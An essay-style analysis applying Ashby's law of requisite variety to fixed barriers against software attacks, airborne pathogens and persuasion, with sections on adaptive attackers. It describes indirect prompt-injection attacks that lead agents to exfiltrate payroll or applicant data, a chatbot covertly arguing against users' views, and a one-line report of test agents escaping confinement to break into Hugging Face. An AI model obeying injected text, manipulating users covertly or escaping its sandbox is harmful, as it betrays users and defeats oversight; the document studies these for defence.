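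## What fixed barriers achieve against software attacks, pathogens and persuasion

A single barrier can replace thousands of responses, so premise 4 can't be true of every table. It could still be roughly true in practice if the barriers people know how to build cover only a small part of what attackers do, or are so burdensome that nobody keeps them in place. Engineers have tested such barriers in software, and medical researchers have tested others against airborne disease. Persuasion is a harder case, because the disturbance is an argument and people need to hear arguments.

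### Memory-safe languages

Programmers using C or C++ have to manage memory themselves. If a mail program sets aside 100 bytes for a sender's name and a stranger sends 120, the extra 20 may overwrite whatever lies next in memory, sometimes including the address of the next instruction. An attacker who chooses those 20 bytes well can take over the machine. This is called a buffer overflow, one of several kinds of memory-safety flaw. In a memory-safe language such as Rust, the compiler rejects most code that could misuse memory like this, and the finished program checks lengths as it runs and stops if the data doesn't fit, whatever the extra 20 bytes contain.

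That effect can be a crash, so the barrier may only turn a takeover into an outage. An outage is better than a takeover for a mail server, but it might not be for a pacemaker.

Google has been writing new parts of Android, its phone operating system, in Rust. The number of memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, according to the security company ThreatDown, and to under 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025). Between 2019 and 2024, their share of all Android vulnerabilities fell from 76% to 24%. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that it dropped below 20% for the first time in 2025. Google achieved this without rewriting all its old code. *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (Google, 2024) recommends concentrating on new code, where most such flaws turn up, because many of those in older code have already been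 found and fixed.

Vander Stoep, who works on Android security at Google, also compares the two kinds of code directly. Google has found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. The historical figure for C and C++ is about 1,000 per million. The Rust estimate is imprecise because it rests on a single flaw, but the gap is much larger than the likely error. A count of one is statistically compatible with a true average of up to about 5.6 flaws in that much code, or 1.1 per million lines, which is still about 900 times lower than the C and C++ figure. A more serious problem is that people have had much longer to find flaws in the C and C++ code.

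The one flaw was a buffer overflow in a program that decodes images, and Google caught it before release. Rust lets programmers mark blocks of code as "unsafe" when the code must do things the compiler can't check, such as controlling hardware, and about 4% of Android's Rust code is in such blocks. A second barrier, Android's memory allocator, made the flaw harmless. It puts forbidden zones around large blocks of memory, so the overflow caused a crash instead of silently corrupting data. But the crash report didn't make clear that an overflow was the cause, which slowed the engineers down.

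The barrier costs its users very little and may even save them money. Compared with C++ changes of similar size, Rust changes need about 20% fewer revisions and spend about 25% less time in review. Google has to undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as comparable C++ changes. Engineers were not assigned to languages at random, so some of the difference could come from who writes Rust and what they use it for, though Vander Stoep says many of them write both.

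Memory safety doesn't stop an attacker with a stolen password, or fix a program that correctly follows a mistaken rule for who may open a file. A perfect barrier against memory flaws would have removed three-quarters of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019, but would remove less than a fifth now. Google's November 2026 update fixed more than 200 vulnerabilities of all kinds (Arghire's *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*, 2026). One was a critical flaw that let attackers run their own code on a phone without the user doing anything. The December update fixed another 85, two of which could allow the same thing (The Hacker News' *Google Fixes Android Video Decoder and IMS Flaws That Could Allow RCE*, 2026). Patching is active defence and needs a separate repair for almost every flaw. The barrier has worked very well against attacks that exploit memory flaws, but the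 remaining classes still take Google a lot of work every month.

### A proved kernel and a helicopter

An operating system's kernel controls the whole machine, so an attacker who subverts it can get around every protection that depends on it. The seL4 microkernel is a very small kernel of about 10,000 lines of C. Its developers wrote down precisely what it should do, then proved that the code does exactly that, using a proof assistant (a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof). They also proved that seL4 enforces integrity (one program can't alter another's data without permission) and confidentiality (it can't read that data without permission either). seL4's *What the Proof Implies* lists several classes of error that the proof excludes, including buffer overflows, memory leaks and arithmetic overflows.

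The proof covers every input the kernel could receive, including those nobody has thought of. If its assumptions hold, an AI that tries a billion inputs has no better chance of causing a buffer overflow in seL4 than a person who tries ten, so the attacker's variety makes no difference against this attack. Integrity also limits the damage from flaws in unverified software. An attacker may exploit a flaw to take over a program that plays sound, but the kernel confines the damage to that program.

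The US defence research agency DARPA tested this approach on real vehicles in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, described in *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017). At the start, a "red team" of professional hackers had six weeks with each vehicle and all its source code, and found serious weaknesses in every one. They connected to a small quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and flew the quadcopter themselves.

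Researchers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software, mostly in a restricted language that rules out memory errors. They proved that it would discard any message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials, and that it would eventually act on every valid message it received. The second proof matters because a quadcopter that ignored all messages would satisfy the first. The red team spent another six weeks attacking it, again with the complete source code, and could not break in by radio.

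For the next round the researchers added seL4 and divided the quadcopter's mission computer into two partitions. One held the verified code that communicated with the ground, and the other ran Linux, an ordinary operating system, with an unverified program that processed camera images. This time the red team started with full administrator rights inside the Linux partition. They wrecked the camera program while the quadcopter was flying but couldn't get out of the partition or affect the flight. Boeing engineers applied the same design to the Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can also carry pilots. According to DARPA's *HACMS*, the red team failed again in a later test, when it attacked the helicopter in the air with two test pilots on board.

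Fisher and colleagues ran the programme, so they had an interest in its success, and six weeks without a break-in doesn't prove that one is impossible. Still, this is unusually good evidence that a defence works. The same kind of team had broken into the same vehicles before the changes, and later had help that few real attackers would get. The trials can also expose mistaken assumptions about the helicopter in the proofs, which in turn can cover attacks that nobody tried.

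The programme's rules excluded attacks on the hardware and any attack that needed physical access. Jamming the radio can still stop messages from arriving, and anyone who steals valid credentials can send valid commands. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the kernel's proofs assume that the hardware works, that about 340 lines of low-level assembly code (on ARM processors) and about 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct, and that devices able to write directly to memory don't misuse that access. The confidentiality proof also doesn't cover timing channels, through which a program can infer secrets from how long operations take. Other seL4 documentation notes that not every property is available on every type of processor. The next section covers opponents who study such a list for a way in.

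Users lose little once the system is running. The helicopter's pilots noticed no difference, and seL4 takes 227 processor cycles to pass a message between programs, compared with 206 for an unverified kernel. The main drawback is the labour of writing the proofs beforehand. The rebuilt quadcopter also lacked a few functions at first, including about a fifth of its satellite navigation.

Even these vehicles have some active defence. The researchers gave the quadcopter a module that detects and responds to floods of messages, and in the last phase they added a geofence, a monitor that takes over if the vehicle is about to leave a permitted area. The geofence works the same way whether malware, a traitor or a software bug is responsible. It resembles Conant and Ashby's error-controlled regulators and is about as narrow as a thermostat.

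### Agents that can't take orders from what they read

An AI agent that handles its user's email reads text written by strangers. If a stranger tells it to forward the payroll file to an outside address, the agent may obey. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. An attacker can word such an instruction in endless ways, so a filter that looks for suspicious wording has to handle the full variety of the attack. Training the model to ignore injected instructions helps, but Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that defences relying on what a model has learned offer no hard guarantees.

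*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, a system that uses two language models. The privileged model receives the user's request but none of the untrusted text. It writes a short program that sets out which tools to use and in what order, such as "find the meeting notes, summarise them, send the summary to Julie". A quarantined model then reads the notes and writes the summary. It has no access to tools, so it cannot carry out a command in the notes to email the payroll file, whatever the command's language or disguise. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and can refuse an action that breaks a security policy.

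Hostile text can still make the summary false or influence which branch the program takes, among those the privileged model has already written. Suppose a user asks for an invoice to be paid and the program takes the account number from the attachment. An attacker who changes the number gets the money without altering any of the program's steps. A policy that allows payments only to known suppliers would prevent this, but somebody has to write it, and it will hold up the first payment to every new supplier.

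On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office tasks while attackers plant instructions in the data, Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its guarantees in place. An undefended system completed 84%, so CaMeL completed about one-twelfth fewer. The losses are likely to fall on requests such as "do whatever my manager's email asks", where the plan depends on text that the planner isn't allowed to see. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which develops a more flexible formal treatment, describes building in the two-model split as "a rigid design choice". This rigidity matters here because the case for general AI in defence rests largely on its ability to change course when something unexpected happens, and CaMeL gets its security by removing some of that ability.

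Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the guarantee can fail when several protected agents work together. They planted an instruction in a job applicants' database to email the data to an outsider, then asked a team of three agents to send a colleague a summary of some applications. One agent fetched the data and a coordinating agent had it summarised, and neither was misled. The coordinator then put the summary into its request to the third agent, which sends messages. That agent treated the request as a trusted instruction from its user, so its privileged model read the planted command and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the outsider. Each agent had followed CaMeL's rules, but text that one agent treated as untrusted became trusted when it reached the next.

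Their repair, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and for untrusted data. On an extended version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Most of the benchmark's attacks fail even without CaMeL, and the attack on the three agents shows that a 0.2% success rate is little guarantee against someone who builds an attack for a particular system. The better reason to trust multi-CaMeL is that its structure keeps untrusted text from reaching any model that can plan. It makes agents less useful, but the loss shrinks as models become more capable and is modest for the strongest.

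Agents with memory raise a similar problem, because text that an agent saves today may come back as part of a request next week. *SPA* (2026) deals with this by completing the plan before any tool runs and by keeping labels attached to saved data. It also finds that strong enforcement makes agents somewhat less useful. In both cases, defenders had to extend the barrier once people began using agents in a new way, but not for each new wording of an attack.

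### Air filters, lamps and vaccines

Air filters work against germs without identifying them. A HEPA filter, the grade common in hospitals, has to catch at least 99.97% of particles 0.3 micrometres across, which is close to the size that gets through most easily. Filtration depends on the size of the particle carrying a virus, so a mutation that defeats every existing vaccine would not help the virus get through. An N95 respirator works on the same principle and has to stop at least 95% of small test particles, if it fits the wearer's face. Far-ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of about 222 nanometres, damages microbes but barely penetrates human skin, so the lamps can be used in occupied rooms. Their effectiveness depends a little more on the type of microbe than a filter's does, because some microbes withstand more light than others.

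The best chamber results for these lamps are striking. Eadie and colleagues, in *Far-UVC (222 nm) efficiently inactivates an airborne pathogen in a room-sized chamber* (2022), sprayed *Staphylococcus aureus* bacteria continuously into a room whose ventilation replaced the air three times an hour. With five lamps on, the steady amount of live bacteria in the air fell by 98.4%. If a source releases germs at a constant rate, the amount in well-mixed air is inversely proportional to the rate of removal:

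load with lamps / load without = 3 / (3 + L)

where L is the number of air changes an hour that would remove as many germs as the lamps do. A ratio of 1.6% gives an L of about 184. No ordinary ventilation system comes close to that.

Results among people are much weaker. *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care for Older Adults* (Shoubridge et al., 2025) tested ultraviolet units in the shared areas of four Australian care homes, comparing periods with the units on and off. The rate of respiratory infection was 9% lower with the units on, but the uncertainty range was from 23% lower to 9% higher. A secondary analysis that followed infections week by week did find a reduction of about 12%. Residents also breathe one another's air in bedrooms and at close range, where the units do little.

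Trials of respirators have the same difficulty. *Medical Masks Versus N95 Respirators for Preventing COVID-19 Among Health Care Workers* (Loeb et al., 2022) reports a trial that assigned 1,009 health workers in four countries to wear either medical masks or respirators. COVID-19 infected 10.5% of the medical mask group and 9.3% of the respirator group, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The trial had no unmasked group, so it doesn't show how respirators compare with wearing nothing. The workers also took off their masks and respirators at home, where many people were catching the disease, and a respirator's bench-test performance applies only while someone is wearing it properly.

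Vaccines have nearly the opposite strengths. A vaccine prepares the immune system for a particular target and protects a person wherever they go. How specific it is depends on the disease. The measles vaccine has protected people since the 1960s, whereas manufacturers revise the influenza vaccine regularly because the virus keeps changing. Scientists have to identify a new pathogen before they can develop a vaccine or drug against it. A filter already in a school would have worked against COVID-19 from the first day. Researchers designed vaccines within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but American and British regulators did not authorise any until that December.

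Several routes of infection remain even when the air is clean. Cholera spreads through water and dengue through mosquitoes. Norovirus spreads through food and dirty hands, as well as through the air near someone vomiting. Each route has its own barriers, such as chlorinated water and bed nets, which also work on many strains. The drawbacks of air barriers are mostly expense, noise and discomfort. Respirators make it hard to talk or eat, and far-ultraviolet lamps produce some ozone, so rooms that use them still need ventilation.

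A partial barrier can still reduce the work left for other defences. If each infected person infects three others on average, an epidemic grows until something prevents two-thirds of those infections. Suppose clean air prevents 40% of them. Each case then leads to 1.8 more, and testing, isolation and vaccines have to prevent only 44% of those to stop the growth. The 40% is hypothetical, and the care-home result suggests that lamps in shared rooms alone would fall well short of it. But clean air should work almost as well against a new strain as against an old one.

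### Whether anything similar exists for persuasion

A filter can remove every particle of a certain size because nobody needs to inhale any of them, but no property separates harmful arguments from useful ones as neatly. A message that a bank is about to fail may be a fraud one day and a useful warning the next. The acceptable set, in Ashby's terms, is also much harder to agree on, because people who want to protect public opinion disagree about which changes of mind count as damage.

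The danger is real within a single conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the experiments on opinions, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a person or an AI that argued for it, and rated their agreement again. The figures below are average shifts compared with people who chatted about something non-political.

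| Persuader | Shift towards the proposal, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching (43 of 56) | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win £1,000. Their coaching consisted of practising against the AI and seeing what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI's average. In the last experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased donations by 6.6 pence on average, and AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

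The AI normally replied in under a second with about 294 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its effect fell by 4.2 points and it did no better than the coached debaters. They suggest that AI persuades more by supplying more information, since the slower version made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. A messaging service could impose the same limit on everyone without detecting AI or judging any argument, which would make it a fixed barrier in the full sense. The barrier would be weak, because about 70% of the effect would remain and an AI that writes slowly can still hold a million conversations at once. It would also deny long, quick answers to everyone who wanted them.

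Most persuaders first have to get someone to listen, which is a large obstacle. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end one of them also had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

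Eight weeks of hidden persuasion by a chatbot moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for one open conversation. In votes on a payment of $1,500 a month, those shifts equal 1 and 21 percentage points. The effect of the hidden persuasion was so small that the experiment can't rule out that it had no effect. Velez and colleagues had chosen a subject that few people have fixed opinions about and that comes up easily in talk about jobs and money. Partway through, they also added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. The chatbot still raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it.

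Lack of opportunity is only part of the explanation. Among people who did receive an argument from the chatbot, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. People who had more of these exchanges were no more persuaded. The hidden arguments were short, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in open conversations. Users rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the unmodified one and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, so a company that made its chatbot argue harder would be easier to catch.

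The two experiments are consistent with each other, because AI persuades strongly in a long conversation on a subject the persuader has chosen, and weakly when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. People's indifference to politics therefore constrains disturbances, though nobody designed it to. It protects them less in other settings. A fraudster, for example, needs to reach only one employee, and can write directly to that person about something that is already part of their job. Velez and colleagues also deliberately kept their instructions restrained and changed only the chatbot's prompt, and they note that further training can make a model more persuasive.

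**Labels, identity checks and delays.** Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling a message as AI-written did not reduce its effect. Warnings about a persuader's motives may work better. Velez and colleagues cite studies in which people were harder to persuade if they had received a short lesson about AI persuasion or thought a chatbot was politically biased. Labels and warnings both still depend on listeners to tell good arguments from bad, and listeners are poor at it. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether listeners thought it had made things up.

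Identity checks restrict who can start a conversation, whatever they intend to say. Hackenburg and colleagues predict that platforms will tighten these checks as AI improves, but they have no measurements of how much that would help. A check would stop a program from posing as a thousand voters, but not a campaign that openly runs its own chatbot or a company that changes the instructions of a chatbot its users already trust. To detect that last case, Velez and colleagues propose that outsiders regularly ask chatbots the same questions and look for politicised changes in the answers. This is active defence, but a fairly narrow program could do much of it.

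Time also weakens persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had disappeared. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about four and a half months later. A compulsory delay before a large bequest or the sale of a house would therefore weaken many different arguments without anyone having to assess them. But the experiments didn't test a persuader who keeps in touch during the delay, and a delay of months is impractical for most decisions.

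Organisations can do better by limiting what a persuaded person can do. If two employees have to approve every large payment, and each has to phone the supplier on a number already on file, a letter that persuades one of them isn't enough to get the payment approved. This is close to CaMeL's design, in which the model that reads strangers' messages can't act on them. As with CaMeL, the checks take extra time on every legitimate payment, and an attacker who persuades both employees still gets through.

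### The active defence that remains

Software has the strongest barriers, and much of its remaining active defence is narrow. A fast, specialised program can do a good part of the work of installing patches, cancelling stolen passwords and restoring backups. Broader judgement is needed for attacks that a barrier's specification doesn't cover, such as when an intruder with valid credentials does things that each look legitimate. A hospital that rebuilt its systems on verified kernels and memory-safe code would still need someone to notice such an intruder, but would have far fewer other alarms. Most hospitals run old software that they can't replace quickly, so for them premise 4 may be a fair description of the next few years even if it is wrong about what is possible.

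Barriers against pathogens lower the dose people receive but don't bring it to zero, and their effect on whole communities remains uncertain after the trials so far. Active defence is therefore still needed to detect outbreaks, trace how they spread, and develop vaccines and drugs for the particular strain. Human specialists can do more of this work than they can in defending a computer network, because they usually have days or months, while network defenders may have only minutes. Better air mainly gives the specialists more time. It doesn't do so for diseases that spread through food or mosquitoes, which require other barriers or a quicker response.

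Defence against persuasion relies more on active measures than defence against software attacks or pathogens does, at least when the goal is to protect what the public believes. The fixed barriers to persuasion are either weak, like slowing messages down, or accidental, like people's lack of interest in politics. Judging whether a claim is true can require knowledge of almost any subject, so persuasion provides the strongest case of the three for the view that defenders need general AI. But an AI that checks claims for a whole population would also be in a position to persuade that population.

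## When the disturbance is an opponent who looks for gaps

The hackers who tested DARPA's quadcopter had six weeks to read its source code and look for a weak point, whereas a water bath has no opponent studying it. In Ashby's basic game, R sees D's move before replying and knows the whole table, which never changes. A real defender may lack these advantages. Ashby knew that a living opponent was a harder case. At the end of his chapter on error-controlled regulators, he describes a predator and its prey, whose threats and parries alternate, and points out that his table is identical to the pay-off matrix in John von Neumann's theory of games. He adds that little more can be said yet, so anyone who applies the law to attackers has to work out what changes when the disturbance is an opponent.

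### Who moves first

In Ashby's five-row table, R can always get *a* by answering rows 1 to 4 with γ and row 5 with β, provided that R sees the row first. With the same table and a different order of play, R does much worse:

| Who sees the other's move | How often R can get *a* |
|---|---|
| R sees D's row | Always |
| Neither sees the other's move | Half the time, at best |
| D sees R's column | Never |

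The middle result comes from rows 4 and 5. Row 4 gives *a* only under γ, and row 5 gives it only under β. If R plays γ more than half the time, D can choose row 5, and if R plays it less than half the time, D can choose row 4. R does best by tossing a coin between β and γ. In the last case, D waits to see R's column and then picks a row where that column has a letter other than *a*. Every column has at least one such row.

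A defender who had a column with *a* in all five rows would win in all three cases. A fixed barrier amounts to such a column, so it works equally well against an unnoticed attack and against an attacker who has read the plans.

If an attack is hidden from the defender, the response can't depend on it. H(R|D) then equals H(R), the two terms cancel, and the defender's range of responses does nothing to reduce variation in the outcome. Until some damage appears, only fixed barriers help. This applies to a general AI as much as to a spam filter. Neither has anything to respond to if an intruder logs in with an employee's real password at the usual hour and does nothing out of the ordinary.

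The order of play also changes the value of randomness. Touchette and Lloyd's proof that acting at random gains nothing doesn't cover an opponent who watches the controller. An opponent who notices that R always plays γ will choose row 5 every time, whereas the coin toss still produces *a* half the time. This supports Adams and colleagues' recommendation of constantly changing systems. But randomness is a poor substitute for a barrier, since a hospital with a 50% chance of surviving each attack has only a 6% chance of surviving four.

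Ashby shows that error-controlled defences, which respond to damage rather than to its cause, can never be perfect. The regulator gets information about the disturbance only through its effect on the essential variables, so the steadier it holds them, the less information it gets. Such defences work in practice because things often go wrong gradually. An animal passes through many stages of dehydration before it dies of thirst, and the early stages prompt it to drink. An intelligent attacker can withhold the early stages. An intruder might spend a month finding a company's backups without disrupting its mail, then encrypt everything in one night. According to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, attackers sometimes delay parts of an operation to keep defenders from seeing their tools, and states gain access to other countries' infrastructure in peacetime for possible use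 later.

### One gap among 4,096

Suppose a defence stops 4,095 of the 4,096 kinds of attack on a mail server. If attacks arrive at random, with every kind equally likely, the defence fails against 0.024% of them, but it fails every time against an attacker who has found the gap.

An attacker may find the gap quickly. In one exercise, Ashby asks how many cards a person must examine, on average, to find a particular card in a pack of 52. The answer is 26.5 for someone who goes through the pack in order, and 52 for someone who puts each card back and reshuffles. By the same arithmetic, an attacker who tries one new kind of attack every second will find the gap after about 34 minutes on average.

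The share of attacks a defence stops is therefore a bad guide to its strength, and the amount of searching an attacker must do to find a gap is a better one. Wentworth's 50-bit password also leaves a single gap, but it is one of 2⁵⁰ possible guesses, so an attacker making a million guesses a second would need about 18 years on average to find it. Locking the account after five wrong guesses would make even a much shorter password hard to find this way.

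A defender may also notice 2,000 failed attempts on a server and block whoever is making them. But attackers can often practice where the defender can't see them. If the server runs open-source software, they can search a copy for flaws on their own machines and approach the real server only once, with an attack that works.

Real networks have many routes in, each with several defences along it. Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026), a paper from an industry body, models this with simple probabilities. Suppose a route has three layers of defence and an attacker has a 10% chance of getting past each. The chance of getting past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If there are 100 such routes and they are independent, the chance that at least one works is

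1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

Extra layers help the defender and extra routes help the attacker. The paper says that its figures are illustrations, not measurements.

In its other example, an attacker can reach a company's data by two routes. A direct attack on the database has about a one in ten billion chance of succeeding (the paper prints one in a billion, but its own figures multiply to less). Phishing a developer who keeps passwords in a browser has a 0.045% chance. An attacker who compares the two will choose the developer, so further work on the database adds no protection.

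An opponent will also look for whatever the layers have in common. If all three layers accept the same administrator's password, and the attacker has a 10% chance of stealing it, the chance of getting through is 10%, not 0.1%. According to the paper, its routes aren't really independent, but shared features can also help the defender, because one measure may close many routes at once.

### An attacker with no entropy

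Now suppose that the attacker who found the gap uses it every day and never tries anything else. D takes only one value, so H(D) is 0. R's moves can't vary with something that never varies, so H(R|D) equals H(R), and the entropy form of the law reduces to

H(E) ≥ −K

Entropy is never negative, so this rules out nothing. The actual outcome is "records stolen" every day, which has an entropy of 0, so the server, like an unplugged one, counts as perfectly regulated by this measure.

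Rare disasters also add very little to outcome entropy. A server that loses all its records on one day in a thousand, and is otherwise safe, has an outcome entropy of 0.011 bits.

The counting form of the law doesn't help here, because its proof assumes that D plays every row at least once. But for every attack the opponent might find, the defender must still have a response that gives an acceptable outcome. This requirement doesn't depend on how often each attack occurs, so it holds however carefully the opponent chooses attacks.

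Repetition does have a disadvantage for the attacker, because a company that notices the daily theft needs to close only one gap. Whether it can do so in time depends on how much damage the first attack does. A day of delayed mail does little harm, but if the first attack takes every patient's records, closing the gap afterward is too late to protect them.

### Rows that nobody listed

Even a defender who sees the attack and has time to respond may have an incomplete table. Roque, Bush and Degni (2016), in *Security is About Control*, use the regulators of cybernetics to model conflicts between attackers and defenders, and argue that attackers can exploit a system because models of it are incomplete. Their case study is abstraction, which means describing something while leaving out details. In the buffer overflow, for example, the programmer thinks of a sender's name as a piece of text.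 That description leaves out whatever lies next to the name in memory, so the programmer's table has no row for the attacker's extra 20 bytes.

Roque and colleagues conclude that the science of security most resembles military science, whose foundations they call analytical and generative rather than normative. They seem to mean that military science can help people analyse a situation and devise plans, but can't give them rules that guarantee success.

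Nobody can say how many rows are missing. Microsoft's *Estimating Hidden Bug Count* describes a way to estimate how many bugs remain in a program, but notes that, strictly speaking, nobody can count them all, partly because some belong to classes that are still unknown. An attacker may also know the table better than its owner does. The survey of cyber asymmetries quotes Rob Joyce, who once led the US National Security Agency's hacking team, as saying that his people took the time to know a network better than those who designed and guarded it, and so knew which technologies were actually there, while the owners knew which ones they had meant to use.

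A proof makes the missing rows easier to find. An attacker who believes seL4's proofs will ignore the verified code and turn to the published list of what the proofs assume or leave out, perhaps starting with timing channels. The defender can use the same list to decide where to add guards. Most software has no such list, so the gap could be anywhere.

Mathematical barriers can have missing rows too. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way to show that a message came from its stated sender, and its designers meant it to withstand quantum computers. Checking a signature is a fixed barrier, because the same test rejects a forgery however the forger made it. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that its Claude Mythos Preview model then found a much better attack in about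 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The researcher working with the model was not an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly gave advice on things like keeping track of ideas.

HAWK relies on the difficulty of a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice could use it in an attack. They had not settled whether such a symmetry could be found efficiently in HAWK's lattice, and the model found one. Of the two agents that looked at the idea, the first dismissed it as infeasible and the second worked out how to exploit it.

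For HAWK-256, a small version of HAWK, the expected number of steps needed to recover a secret key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸. A computer doing a billion of these steps per second would need under five minutes instead of 585 years. According to Wetmore's *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (2026), HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme.

The attack showed that HAWK was weaker than people believed, but it didn't break the scheme completely. It remains impractical against larger keys, and doubling the key size would restore the original security level, though it would also remove much of HAWK's appeal. Nobody had deployed HAWK, and the review is meant to find such flaws. Researchers completely broke an earlier candidate, SIKE, in an hour on a laptop.

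The same project attacked AES, a cipher that the US adopted as a standard in 2001 and cryptographers have studied more than almost any other. The model made the best attacks on a weakened version, with 7 of the usual 10 rounds of scrambling, 200 to 800 times faster. Those attacks are still completely impractical, and the full cipher is unaffected. Long scrutiny is therefore evidence of strength, but two years of scrutiny by human experts was not enough for HAWK.

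Isolation can also fail. In July 2026, OpenAI test agents that were supposed to be confined reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face.

### Paddy and Brian

If a system has many gaps, a defender can search far harder than an attacker and still lose. Anderson showed this with a calculation in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). In his example, Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to break into a British Army computer to get a list of informers, and Brian has to stop him. The computer runs a large product like Windows 2000, which Anderson supposes has a million bugs, each of which takes a tester a billion hours to find on average. A tester therefore finds one of the million about every 1,000 hours.

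Paddy has a day job and can test for only 1,000 hours a year, so he finds one bug. Brian has the source code, dozens of PhDs and the help of allied governments, which together give him 10 million hours a year. The chance that he has found any particular bug after t hours is

1 − e^(−t/1,000,000,000)

After a year, Brian has found about 10,000 bugs, but the chance that Paddy's is among them is only 1%. (Anderson gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, which would require 100 million hours of testing, so he understates Paddy's advantage under his own assumptions.) Brian would need 69 years to have an even chance of finding the bug that Paddy found in his first year.

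Anderson considers three ways out. Perhaps only 1% of the bugs matter for security, in which case Paddy needs a hundred volunteers, or some trading with other groups, which is still far less effort than Brian's. A single fix might also remove many bugs at once. If half are stack overflows, a common kind of buffer overflow, a new compiler might eliminate them all. That compiler would be a fixed barrier, but it would only double the time Paddy needs, from one year to two. To limit him to one bug in a century, barriers would have to remove 99% of the bugs.

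The remaining option is to make the security-critical part of the system so small that people can find all its bugs. Anderson thought this unlikely soon, because software companies have to please the developers who write for their platforms, and a minimal core makes applications harder to write. The seL4 kernel has about 10,000 lines of code, compared with 35 million in Windows 2000, but few organisations have built their systems on anything like it.

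AI gives both sides more hours. One might expect this to leave the balance as it was if both speed up equally, but on Anderson's assumptions it doesn't:

| Speed-up for both sides | Bugs Paddy finds in a year | Chance that Brian has found any one of them | Paddy's bugs that Brian has missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1% | 1 |
| 100 times | 100 | 63% | 37 |
| 1,000 times | 1,000 | 99.995% | 0.05 |

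A moderate speed-up makes things much worse for Brian, but a large one almost solves his problem by the end of the year, because he starts to run out of bugs to find. Paddy doesn't have to wait that long, though. With a thousandfold speed-up, after about five weeks he has 37 bugs that Brian has missed. Brian would be safer if he got the faster tools first.

The calculation also assumes that Brian fixes everything he finds and that nobody writes new code. Anderson expected that after ten years Brian would have sent Microsoft so many reports that the company would ignore them.

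Above all, it assumes that the bugs eventually run out. The survey of asymmetries says that the supply is probably finite, but that people keep finding bugs at a rate consistent with an infinite one. *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, which also discusses Anderson's argument, found that the decline in two old operating systems, Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1, was much slower than in an earlier study. Both findings concern human searchers, who may have been too slow to reduce the total much.

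It also matters whether the two sides find the same bugs. The survey gives a hypothetical example of a strong defensive AI that finds and fixes a million bugs and a weaker offensive AI that finds a thousand. If both draw at random from a large pool, the attacker will almost certainly find a bug the defender missed. Even a defender who had found 99.9% of the pool would have only a 37% chance of having found all thousand of the attacker's bugs. But if the stronger AI finds every bug the weaker one does, the attacker has none left to exploit. The attacker then needs an AI at least as capable as the defender's, which is the reverse of the usual argument.

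### The attacker also faces variety

From an intruder's point of view, the defender's arrangements are the disturbances, and the intruder is the regulator trying to reach a particular outcome. Suppose a network could have any of 64 layouts (6 bits) and each of the intruder's methods works against 8 of them. The intruder needs at least 8 methods, and 3 bits of information to choose among them. To get that information, the intruder may have to probe the network, which can set off an alarm. A stolen administrator's password that works in all 64 layouts would remove the need for multiple methods and for information about the layout, much as a barrier does for a defender.

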